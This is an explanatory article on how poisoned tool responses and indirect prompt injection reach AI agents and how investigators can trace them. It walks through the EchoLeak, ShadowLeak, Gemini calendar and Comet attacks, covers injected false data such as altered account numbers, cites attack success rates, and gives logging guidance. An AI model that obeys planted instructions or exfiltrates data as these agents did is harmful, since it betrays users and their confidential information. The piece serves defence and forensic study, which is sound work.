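# Tool-Response Data Poisoning in AI Agents: Tracing Which Content Reached the Model and Which Decisions It Changed

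## What tool-response data poisoning is

Tool-response data poisoning is an attack on an AI agent through the data its tools return. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model can request a tool, such as a web search, a mailbox or a database query, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The attacker only needs write access to something the agent will later read, such as a web page, a shared document or a row in a customer database. They do not need access to the model, the agent's software or the user's request, and the tool itself can be working correctly.

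The harm usually appears later and elsewhere, for example as a payment to the wrong account or a file sent to a stranger. An investigator works backwards from that action to reconstruct what was in the model's context when it acted.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives each time it is queried. Initially, the context contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then either produces a final answer for the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the context and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. A single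 user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose a user asks an office agent to pay a paper supplier's March invoice. The run might take four model calls.

| Model call | New in the context | The model's decision | Wiki page in the context? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | System prompt, tool descriptions, the request | Search the mailbox for the invoice | No |
| 2 | The invoice email | Open the company wiki's page on this supplier | No |
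| 3 | The wiki page | Pay the invoice to the account number on that page | Yes |
| 4 | The payment confirmation | Tell the user that the payment went out | Yes |

The wiki page is still in the context at call 4, although the agent fetched it for call 3. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new context within a run begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the history carries over when the user sends another message in the same conversation. A bad tool response therefore stays in the context for every later decision until something removes it. Codex does this through compaction, which replaces the context with a shorter version once it grows past a set length. In the early version of compaction, the model wrote a summary to replace the context. Such a summary can still contain a false account number after the page it came from is gone.

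### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

Before the model processes the context, software converts it into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model predicts the next token from the ones so far. The system prompt, the user's request and the wiki page all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A database engine can receive a command and the user's values separately, through a parameterised query, so that nothing in the values can run as a command. A language model has no equivalent. In the post's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model has no built-in way to treat the recruiter's request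 as an instruction and the hidden line only as text to be scored.

Agent software labels the parts of a prompt. The interface behind Codex attaches a role to each message in the initial prompt (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and developers also train models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. David C regards such measures as adding a distinction that the technology itself does not make. He thinks they reduce the risk, but that there is a good chance nothing will ever remove it entirely. For an investigator, a label on a tool response is therefore good evidence of where the text came from but no evidence of how the model treated it.

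An attack is an indirect prompt injection when the model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads, as if they came from its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*, when discussion of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that an outsider could plant prompts in material a system was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. Text on a web page could affect the assistant in the browser's sidebar even if it was invisible to human visitors. They described retrieval as blurring the line between data and instructions, which is still true of today's agents, and these have many more tools for an attacker to misuse.

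### The definition and its neighbours

The standard label for the attack comes from *ATLAS* (2026), a numbered catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Under AML.T0099, "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning", an adversary manipulates data in a source that an agent can reach through a tool, such as a document repository, database, code repository, search index or outside data service. The source may be one that the victim owns, trusts or has connected. The adversary may also shape the content so that common queries retrieve it. An older, shorter wording in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covered only content on the victim's own system, so incident write-ups that rely on it may use the label more narrowly.

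A page that the agent fetches directly from the attacker's own website may count as "Drive-by Compromise" (AML.T0078) rather than AML.T0099. The difference matters little for tracing, because in both cases a working tool has returned the attacker's text and the investigator has to find the same kind of log entry. MITRE rates the maturity of AML.T0099 as only "Feasible" and that of AML.T0078 as "Demonstrated". The lower rating offers little reassurance, because the two entries describe nearly the same event and the rating depends partly on which entry a known case falls under.

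A compromised tool is a different problem, which MITRE classifies as AML.T0110, "AI Agent Tool Poisoning". The attacker tampers with the description the model reads when it chooses a tool, the tool's code, or the responses the tool returns. In MITRE's example of tampered code, an email tool sends the requested message but silently adds a blind-copy recipient, which works without the model following any malicious text. Tampered responses are hard for an investigator to distinguish from poisoned data because the two look the same in the log, where each appears as a tool response containing malicious content.

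An investigator can tell the two apart by checking the source. If the wiki contains the false account number, the tool worked correctly and the wiki needs attention. If the wiki contains the correct number, and its edit history shows that nobody has fixed it since the tool read it, the tool is suspect, and so is every other response it has returned.

In AML.T0080, "AI Agent Context Poisoning", the adversary lastingly changes an agent's behaviour, either through its memory (text the agent saves and reads back in later sessions) or through a conversation thread whose earlier messages stay in the context. The attack can start with a poisoned tool response, since MITRE names indirect prompt injection as one way to plant a memory. With memory, the two techniques are fairly easy to tell apart by checking whether the agent saved something. With threads, the distinction is less clear. An instruction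 from a wiki page that stays in the history of a long conversation already has the persistence MITRE describes, without any further step by the attacker, so it seems reasonable for one incident to carry both labels.

### False data and hidden instructions

An attacker who can edit the supplier's wiki page can replace the account number with their own, or leave the number alone and add text telling the agent to, for example, mail the supplier list to an outside address. AML.T0099 covers both attacks, but they leave very different traces.

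A hidden instruction tends to leave two signs. The page contains wording aimed at a machine, which is out of place in a list of payment details, and if the model complies, the log shows a tool call that the user's request does not explain. A false account number leaves neither sign. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that run across many queries, describes a similar case, in which the plan can follow the user's intended steps exactly while an attacker-chosen value, such as a bank account, ends up as the destination. In the four-call run above, the poisoned and clean versions use the same tools in the same order and differ in one argument of one call. Nothing in the log marks that argument as wrong, so a reviewer would have to know the supplier's real account number to spot it.

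Even then, the investigator has found only an error, which may not be an attack. The training data for safer agents in *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) separates misinformation from indirect prompt injection and groups false, outdated and unreliable claims under misinformation. This grouping makes sense because an account number the supplier stopped using last year and one a thief entered yesterday look the same in a tool response and differ only in the history of the source.

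Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied a more aggressive form of false data, in which the attacker's text passes itself off as information the agent has reason to trust. An email body, for instance, can contain text that the model misreads as a second email from a known sender. They set out the difference from injected instructions formally. Let I be the instructions in the context, D<sub>T</sub> the trusted data (such as the sender field that the mail system fills in) and D<sub>U</sub> the untrusted data (such as the body of the email). The attacker can only add material, D<sub>A</sub>, to D<sub>U</sub>. Then:

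- Instruction injection succeeds when the model's output is almost what it would have been with D<sub>A</sub> inside I. The agent performs the attacker's task.
- Data injection succeeds when the output is almost what it would have been with D<sub>A</sub> inside D<sub>T</sub>. The agent still performs the user's task, with the attacker's data.

The altered account number on the wiki requires even less than this, because the model only has to read it as ordinary page content and use it.

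Choi and colleagues then tested both attacks against state-of-the-art agent defences. Instruction injection succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, and data injection up to 50.0%, which is a maximum rather than a typical rate. The gap exists because the defences try to keep data from acting as instructions, which false data doesn't need to do. Searching old logs for suspicious commands has the same limitation. It may find hidden instructions quite reliably, but it will miss a wrong number.

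(Choi and colleagues use "indirect prompt injection" for both attacks. The narrower sense, instructions only, is more useful to an investigator, precisely because the two leave different traces.)

### Exposure and influence

An artifact is any one identifiable piece of content, such as a page, an email or a database record. An investigation has to determine both the artifact's exposure, meaning whether it was in the context of a given model call, and its influence, meaning whether the model's decision at that call would have been different, or less likely, without it.

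If the log preserves the full context of every call, it shows when the model was exposed to the wiki page, which was absent from calls 1 and 2 and present in calls 3 and 4. The log can't show whether the page influenced the model, because that depends on what the model would have done without it. Influence has to be inferred from the match between the page and the action, from what the model does in similar cases, or from replay, which means running the recorded call again with the page removed or replaced. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, likewise treats a recorded flow of content as indicating only that one item may have contributed to another. The survey also separates influence from justification, since a tool output can sway a decision without being a good reason for it, and a false memory can cause an action without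 giving it any support.

Knowing which content reached the model still helps determine which decisions it changed. An artifact cannot have influenced a call if it was absent from the call's context and had left no trace there through a summary, a saved memory or an earlier decision. Checking exposure therefore narrows the list of possible causes, often by a great deal, but it doesn't prove that any of them influenced the call.

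Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* how much exposure to an injection can differ from obeying it. They ran eight open-weight models through AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and similar tasks with planted attacks, and labelled each model turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model went on to obey it. (This definition is narrower than the one above, which also counts injections from earlier tool calls that are still in the context.) They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activations just before it began to write. On attacks, tasks and system prompts that the classifiers had not seen, the best one for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation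 gives 1.

The injection can be detected quite reliably from the models' internal states, but those signals don't determine how the models behave. Even a very good detector of exposure therefore can't show what a model did in response. On the harder AgentDojo settings, without the researchers' added defence, attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 34.6% against Qwen3.5-27B. When Dong and colleagues rewrote injections until they compromised Qwen3-8B, the classifier still detected exposure almost perfectly, at 0.999.

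The poisoning in the invoice run could also be harmless. Suppose the attacker adds the instruction to email out the supplier list but leaves the account number alone. The agent opens the page, pays the right account, tells the user so, and sends no email. The poisoned page is in the context for two model calls but doesn't change what the agent does.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, labels runs of this kind "No observable engagement", meaning that the injection is in the context, the model's reasoning never mentions it, and the attacked action does not occur. When the payload is an instruction with a known aim, the missing action and the lack of any mention in the model's written reasoning are decent evidence that the injection had no effect. But if the attacker had changed the account number instead, the reasoning might also not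 have mentioned it, and the money would have gone to the attacker.

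## How malicious content reaches the context

In the invoice run, the false account number reached the model because the agent opened a wiki page. An outsider's text can also reach the model through a document store that software searches on the agent's behalf, or through a message sent to the agent's user. These routes differ in who can write to the source, what makes the agent read it, and how long the text can sit there before the agent reads it. They can also overlap, as in EchoLeak, probably the best-known case, where the attacker's text arrived by email and entered the context through a search.

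### Live tool calls

An agent can fetch malicious content while working on a task, either because the user named the source or because a search returned it. The content might be a web page, an issue on a code-hosting site or a record from an outside service. The agent's software usually converts it to text before it enters the context.

Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public code repository, and a customer can often fill in a comment field that a support agent's query later returns. Researchers disagree about who is likely to put malicious content on web pages. In *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) let the attacker write only in a page's advertising banner, arguing that an honest site owner would not sabotage their own page. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion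 addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, third parties such as employers posting job listings 17.6%, and ordinary users 1.8%.

Most of these operators wanted to disrupt AI crawlers or stop them reusing content, and few were trying to steal anything, so the two views are compatible. The search matched 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions, and the researchers then checked the matches for false positives. This method would have missed a wrong account number or an instruction worded as normal business prose.

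Planted text can last a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. However, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone by January 2026, three months after the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues add that a missing injection may mean the site shows automated browsers a different page. An investigator who opens an affected page weeks after the run may therefore find it clean, even though the agent received the poisoned version.

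The clearest malicious case comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025, the team found a scam ad for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer. The team also found pages intended to trigger unauthorised payments or destroy data. It rated all the pages by the attacker's intent because defenders have little visibility into which techniques succeed.

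A company that scans the web can see planted text, but only the agent's operator has a record of what the model did after reading it. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google worked from a repository of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, excluding social media. daily.dev, a news aggregator for developers, summarises the result as mostly pranks, search-ranking tricks and basic experiments, with malicious detections up 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures track planted text, so they give little indication of how many agents followed it.

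### Retrieval stores

A retrieval store is a searchable collection of copied text. Documents enter it when someone uploads them or when a connector synchronises a folder, wiki or mailbox. Software extracts the text and splits it into passages, often of a few hundred words. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

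When a query arrives, the same model converts it into a vector *q*, and the store scores each passage vector *p*, commonly by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software inserts the text of the few highest-scoring passages into the context.

Anyone who can add to an indexed source can write to the store, and for a mailbox that means anyone who can send it an email. The user's question triggers the read. In many products the software runs the search before it calls the model, so the log may contain no tool call from the model requesting the poisoned document. The document reaches the model only when somebody asks a question close enough to it in meaning, which could take minutes or months, or never happen. An attacker can shorten the delay by writing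 about subjects that people often ask about.

The store complicates an investigation in two ways. When the original document is deleted, its passages stay in the store until the next synchronisation. The store also returns only the few highest-ranked passages, and documents added later can change the ranking, so running the same query today may not return what the agent received last month.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) used this route against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* from the findings of Aim Security, which discovered the vulnerability. The attacker sent an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, retrieval placed the email in the context next to confidential material. Copilot followed the email's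 hidden instructions and added to its answer an image whose web address contained the confidential data. The chat window loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

The victim saw very little of this. The answer didn't cite the email, because the attacker had instructed Copilot not to, and the image looked like a broken link. The image request went through a Microsoft Teams service, so a company watching its own network would probably have seen ordinary traffic to Microsoft. The attacker's server log would have shown a request from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's address. Microsoft, which ran the service, was in a much better position to check what Copilot had retrieved and written.

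Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes two severity ratings for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

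*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, which the victim then had to click. This attack would have left an investigator more evidence than EchoLeak, which needed no click, because the victim may remember clicking and the browser may have recorded it.

Responders often plan separately for the two halves of such an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), for example, has one playbook for prompt injection arriving over several channels and another for poisoned retrieval. An EchoLeak investigation would need both playbooks.

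### Phishing

In the third route, the attacker sends someone an email, a calendar invitation or a shared file, and that person's agent reads it. Unlike ordinary phishing, this attack doesn't have to fool the recipient, who may never look at the message.

Anyone who knows a user's email address can write to that user's calendar by sending an invitation. Google Calendar often adds invitations to the schedule as soon as they arrive, before the user has accepted them (Captain, 2026, *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*). Users can change a setting so that it adds only invitations they have responded to by email.

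The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at Miggo Security carried out with a malicious calendar invitation. The invitation had no effect until the user asked Gemini, Google's assistant, an innocent question about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings for a particular day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company set-ups, the attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

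The attacker probably has some control over when the model reads an invitation, because the invitation has a date and a question about Tuesday brings up Tuesday's events. The data left through the calendar's own sharing, so a monitor that checks for connections to unfamiliar servers would not have detected this. The evidence available to the user was the extra event, if they noticed it.

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, left even less evidence on the customer's side. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a crafted email in a connected Gmail account that led the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox, add it to an attacker's web address, and visit that address. The agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser history and the employer's device monitoring could be complete and still contain no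 trace of the theft. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

An agent that runs in the user's own browser leaves local traces, though they may not look suspicious. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* describes how researchers at Zenity Labs planted instructions in an invitation and waited for the user to ask Comet to deal with the appointment. In one version, Comet opened local files and sent out their contents in what the browser treated as a normal page request. In another, it opened the user's already unlocked password vault and sent out the passwords. Perplexity responded with a hard-coded block on Comet's access to local files, but some other protections depend on the user changing a setting.

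Researchers staged all four of these attacks on assistants and reported them to the vendors, and the published accounts describe no victims. Criminals do seem interested, however. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to use against AI agents, and *Вы видите приглашение, ИИ — приказ* (Antipov, 2026) describes an attack called PromptSpy in which a person sees an invitation and the AI reads an order. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none, since EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would have left almost no trace for customers to find.

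### What changes on the way

The text that reaches the model often differs from the text the attacker wrote. A log may contain either version or both, and an investigator needs to know which.

**Conversion to plain text** strips out formatting, so text that was hidden on the page looks the same as text that was visible. About 87% of the 15,387 injections in Khodayari and colleagues' full data set were invisible to human visitors, for instance because the letters matched the background colour. Conversion also seems to make models more likely to obey injections. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, in four formats. The models obeyed 3.9% of the time with plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% with formats that kept more of the page's structure.

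Sometimes conversion removes the injection altogether. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the fields that a server sends before the page itself. Those injections reach the model only if the tool passes on the raw response. Finding an injection on a page therefore doesn't show that the agent was exposed to it.

**Truncation** has a similar effect. If a tool returns only the first part of a long page, the rest never enters the context. A cut in the middle of an injection leaves a fragment that may look meaningless, while a cut just after the injection removes the text after it that would have shown it was out of place.

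**Splitting** a document into passages can separate text from the details that identify its source. The sender's address may end up in one passage and the account number in the next, so the model receives the number without seeing where it came from. An instruction split across two passages may enter the context only in part, and a search for the full wording will find neither half. In these cases, the investigator's best clue is the passage's link to its parent document.

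Defensive filters also alter content. In Li and colleagues' tests, when a detector called PromptGuard 2 flagged an injection, the agent discarded the whole tool response. They also describe PromptArmor, which deletes only the suspicious instructions. A log taken before such a filter contains an injection that the model never received. If the log is taken after the filter, the removed content is missing, and the agent may appear to behave oddly because it lacked information it needed.

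**Summarising by another model** probably makes malicious content hardest to recognise. Some agents have a second model condense a page before the main model reads it. The summary uses new words, so searching for the attacker's text fails. It can also turn a command into a plain statement, such as "payments to this supplier now go to the following account", which keeps the false claim but removes the wording addressed to a machine that would have exposed it.

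**Relay by a sub-agent** splits the evidence between two logs. A main agent may delegate research to a sub-agent, which has its own context, and receive only a short report. The poisoned page then appears in the sub-agent's log, while the main agent's log contains the report, which appears to come from a reliable source. An investigator with only the main agent's log can see where the bad claim came in, but not the page behind it. Wang and colleagues include messages between agents among the items a trace should record, and they list tracing across several agents as an open research problem.

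### How content flows back

Anything an agent writes can become a source for a later run. The event that Gemini created, for example, carried private data to the attacker and also stayed on the calendar, where any assistant asked about that day could read it.

Suppose the office agent pays the supplier's March invoice and then saves the account number in a payments file. In April the user asks it to pay the next invoice, and it takes the account number from that file. By then someone may have corrected the wiki, and the agent may not open the wiki during the April run anyway. A check of the April run would correctly find no exposure to the poisoned page, but the money would still go to the thief. The only link between the page and the April payment is the March step in which the agent wrote the file.

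A later model or a human reviewer also has more reason to believe the false number in the payments file, where it is part of the agent's own record of a completed payment, than on the wiki, where anyone with access could have entered it. If the retrieval store indexes both the file and the old wiki page, one query can return both, and they will appear to confirm each other.

The same thing happens between agents. If the office agent emails the account number to a colleague whose own agent reads the mailbox, the number reaches that second agent much as a phishing email would, except that the sender is trustworthy and unaware that anything is wrong. Unlike saved memory, these files and messages look like normal work products, and nobody cleaning out the agent's memory would think to examine them.

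### How often injections succeed

Current attack success rates range from zero to well over half, depending on the model, the setting, the number of attempts and the defences. Li and colleagues tested agents on 560 cases involving shopping, code repositories and daily errands. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model), as reported by VentureBeat. The figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. Both give single figures that don't separate the model's own resistance from any safeguards around it, so the table has a dash there.

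| Model | Setting | Attack budget | Added defences | Success rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | AgentDyn | One standard attack template | None | 37.8% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | AgentDyn | One standard attack template | Spotlighting (marks tool responses as untrusted) | 27.6% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | AgentDyn | Attacks adapted to each scenario | None | 5.6% | Li and colleagues |
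| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AgentDyn | Attacks adapted to each scenario | None | 3.0% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | None | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | None | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | None | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | Anthropic's safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
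| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and graphical interface | 1 attempt | – | 0.2% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tool use and graphical interface | 15 attempts | – | 2.0% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not comparable with the rows above | – | 0% | The Decoder |

Newer models do better. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, scored 5.5% on the test where Opus 5 scored 2.0%. But the low AgentDyn rates for recent models may understate how vulnerable they are. Li and colleagues think the standard attack templates were probably in those models' training data, and they describe their own attacks as relatively weak against frontier models.

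Strong defences can also be expensive. On GPT-4o, a system called DRIFT, which plans the task in advance and checks later steps against the plan, cut attack success to 0.8%. It also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 55.5% to 27.1%. CaMeL, which fixes the program of steps before the agent reads any outside data, stopped every attack and completed no tasks at all. (AgentDyn's tasks all require the agent to change its plan along the way, which is hard on this kind of defence.)

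The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send many emails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower reported figure of 63% suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so an average rate may be a poor guide to any particular agent.

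Developers' prompt injection results are difficult to compare. VentureBeat surveyed safety documents and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings, OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. The most detailed numbers are therefore Anthropic's measurements of its own models.

Because the rates are low, most injections that an investigator finds in a recent model's context will have changed nothing. The rates are much less useful when the suspected artifact contains false data, because these tests measure only whether an agent carried out an attacker's task.

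## What has to be recorded

An investigator can trace the false account number in the invoice run only if the agent's operator saved the number when the agent read it. By the time someone notices the payment, the wiki page may have changed, and the model's context is gone unless the operator kept a copy. The operator has to decide in advance what to record about tool responses, writes to retrieval stores, and the state of the conversation at each model call.

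*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for collecting evidence from multi-agent systems. The design grades a system by what its operator set up before the incident, and the grade limits how strong any later finding can be. A system with no sealed records stays at the lowest level of evidence, however careful the investigation is.

### Tool responses

| Field | Investigator's question |
| --- | --- |
| Raw body, as the tool returned it | What did the source send, including text hidden from human readers? |
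| Version placed in the context | What did the model receive? |
| Source address, after any redirects | Which page, file or database row needs examining? |
| Arguments of the call | What did the agent request, and did an earlier tool response supply any part of the request? |
| Times of request and response | Which version of the source was live, and which decisions came later? |
| Identity used (account or access token) | Whose permissions applied, and who else would have received the same content? |
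| Content hash | Are two copies identical, and has the stored copy changed? |

A content hash is a short value computed from the bytes of the content. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes whatever the length of the input. Changing one digit of an account number in the content gives a very different hash.

The raw body and the version in the context both matter because conversion, truncation and filters can change the text. An operator could store only the raw body and rerun the converter later, but this requires the same version of the converter. It also fails if the converter is a language model that words its summary differently each time.

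The record should also include error messages. When a request fails, many agents pass the server's error text to the model, and whoever controls the server can write that text.

Each stored response also needs an identifier that appears in the context record, with an explicit link between the two. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim et al., 2026) tested this on 64 cases from saved runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks, all with answers that a program could check. Two language models had to identify the record supporting each finding, while the study varied the evidence shown and the links from identifiers to records. Explicit links increased the share of well-supported findings for both models, but renaming the identifiers did not consistently help. The study scored correct answers separately from supported ones, which seems right for investigations too, since someone who blames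 the wiki page because it is the only plausible source may be correct without having evidence.

Fetching the page again is a poor substitute for a record of what the tool returned. Even if nobody has edited the page since the run, an investigator using their own account may see a different version from the one the agent received. The wiki's edit history is better evidence because it shows what the page contained at 14:30 on the day of the payment, but the tool may have returned an older cached copy or only the first half of the page.

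### Writes to a retrieval store

| Field | Investigator's question |
| --- | --- |
| Writer (user account, connector or agent) | Who added this passage, and what else did they add? |
| Source document and its version | Where did the passage come from? |
| Passage text | What would the model have received? |
| Embedding-model version | Why did the passage match the query? |
| Prior value | What did this write replace? |
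| Deletion marker (an entry that remains after the passage is gone) | When did the passage stop being available? |
| For each query: its text, the time, and the identifiers and ranks returned | Which passages did the agent receive, and in what order? |

The record in the last row is the strongest evidence of exposure, and querying the index later can't replace it. Suppose the store returns the three best passages for a query. In March they scored 0.88, 0.84 and 0.81, and the third was poisoned. In April a colleague uploads two policy documents that score 0.86 and 0.83 on the same query. The poisoned passage now ranks fifth, so an investigator who repeats the query in May doesn't see it and may wrongly clear it. An investigator may also wrongly blame a poisoned passage that appears in the May results but was added after the run.

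Changing the embedding model has a larger effect, because every passage gets a new vector and every score changes. Permissions also affect the results, since many stores leave out passages that the person asking isn't allowed to read. Some stores use approximate search, which trades a little accuracy for speed, and may return slightly different passages after someone rebuilds the index, even if the contents are identical.

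### Conversation state

| Field | Investigator's question |
| --- | --- |
| Full context for each model call, in order | What could have affected this decision? |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Which standing instructions applied, and did anyone alter a tool's description? |
| Compaction summaries, linked to the text they replaced | Did a false claim survive after its source left the context? |
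| Model version | Which model made the decision? |
| Sampling settings | How much could the answer vary between runs? |
| The model's complete output | What did the model request or write? |

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's predictions. Raising the best-known setting, temperature, makes the output more varied. These settings and the exact model version matter mainly for replay. The model name an application requests may be only an alias. In the examples in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the application requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613".

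The Coalition for Secure AI regards preserving the model's raw output as essential, because a model generally won't give exactly the same answer twice, even with the same input and system prompt.

A log of the application's requests may not contain the full context. Some services keep the conversation history on their servers, so the application sends only the new message and a conversation identifier. OpenTelemetry gives AWS Bedrock's agent sessions and OpenAI's Assistant threads as examples. With such a service, the request that led to the payment might contain only a wiki page and an identifier. The operator would have to rebuild the rest from earlier requests, without knowing for certain what the service had shortened or dropped.

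### Snapshots and write logs

An operator can record the state of a store or an agent's memory by copying all of it at intervals, or by keeping an append-only log, in which software adds an entry for every write and never changes old entries. To reconstruct the state at time *t* from the log, the operator takes the latest entry for each passage at or before *t* and leaves the passage out if that entry is a deletion.

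Suppose the office agent had found the supplier's details in a retrieval store, and that the store's history looked like this:

| Time | Event | Account number in the store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March, 09:00 | A connector adds the passage | Ends in 4471 (correct) |
| 9 March, 10:05 | Someone overwrites it | Ends in 9920 (false) |
| 9 March, 14:30 | The agent pays the invoice | Ends in 9920 |
| 9 March, 17:40 | Someone restores the old text | Ends in 4471 |

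Nightly snapshots from 8 and 9 March both contain the correct number, so an investigator comparing them would find no change. The write log shows the false number at 14:30 and the accounts that made both edits. More frequent snapshots would narrow the gap, but each one copies the whole store, and none records who made an edit.

A write log covers only writes that go through the logging software. An administrator who edits the database directly, or restores it from a backup, may leave no entry. Replaying years of entries is also slow. A sensible compromise is to take periodic snapshots and log every write in between. Comparing the two can also reveal errors in either. If the state rebuilt from the log doesn't match the next snapshot, something wrote to the store without leaving an entry.

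Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, describes such a log for agent memory. The product stores the full new text at every write and links each change to the session that made it. If the agent's software doesn't send the text, Latitude records that a change happened and displays "Content not captured". Because Latitude builds this history from the agent's own reports, an edit made directly in the memory database would presumably be missing. Latitude orders versions by when each reported operation ended, which may differ from the order in which the database applied two nearly simultaneous writes.

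The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to copy the vector database before they contain an incident. That copy is useful, but it shows only what the database held when the incident was discovered. In the example above, a copy made on 10 March would look clean.

### How two published schemas compare

The Coalition for Secure AI's incident response framework lists twelve attributes for logging AI systems. Three look relevant to a poisoned tool response: `retrieved_docs`, `tool_calls` and the pair `trace_id/session_id`, which links events from the same session. None of the twelve descriptions covers the body of a tool response. `tool_calls` records which tools the agent invoked, and a companion table adds their arguments and error rates. `retrieved_docs` tracks the documents a search fetched, but its description doesn't specify whether to keep their text or just their names.

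The framework defines `prompt_text` as the raw text or structured request sent to the model, which could be read generously to include the body. From the second call onwards, that request normally includes earlier tool responses, so an operator who logged every complete request would have the wiki page. But an operator who logged only what the user typed could also reasonably believe they had followed the framework, and their log would not contain the page.

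The framework's forensics guidance calls for recording system prompts, user prompts and other parameters, and for accurate logs of interactions with outside tools. It also recommends keeping the logs of the outside components themselves, such as web servers and databases. An engineer who recorded only the attributes on the framework's list would miss much of this.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that software emits about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named fields. The project's conventions for generative AI are unsettled. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), a post for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, when version 1.42.0 of the core conventions came out. On 21 August the new repository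 was still labeled "Development" and had no official release. Almost every current entry in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the old list of fields, is now marked as moved.

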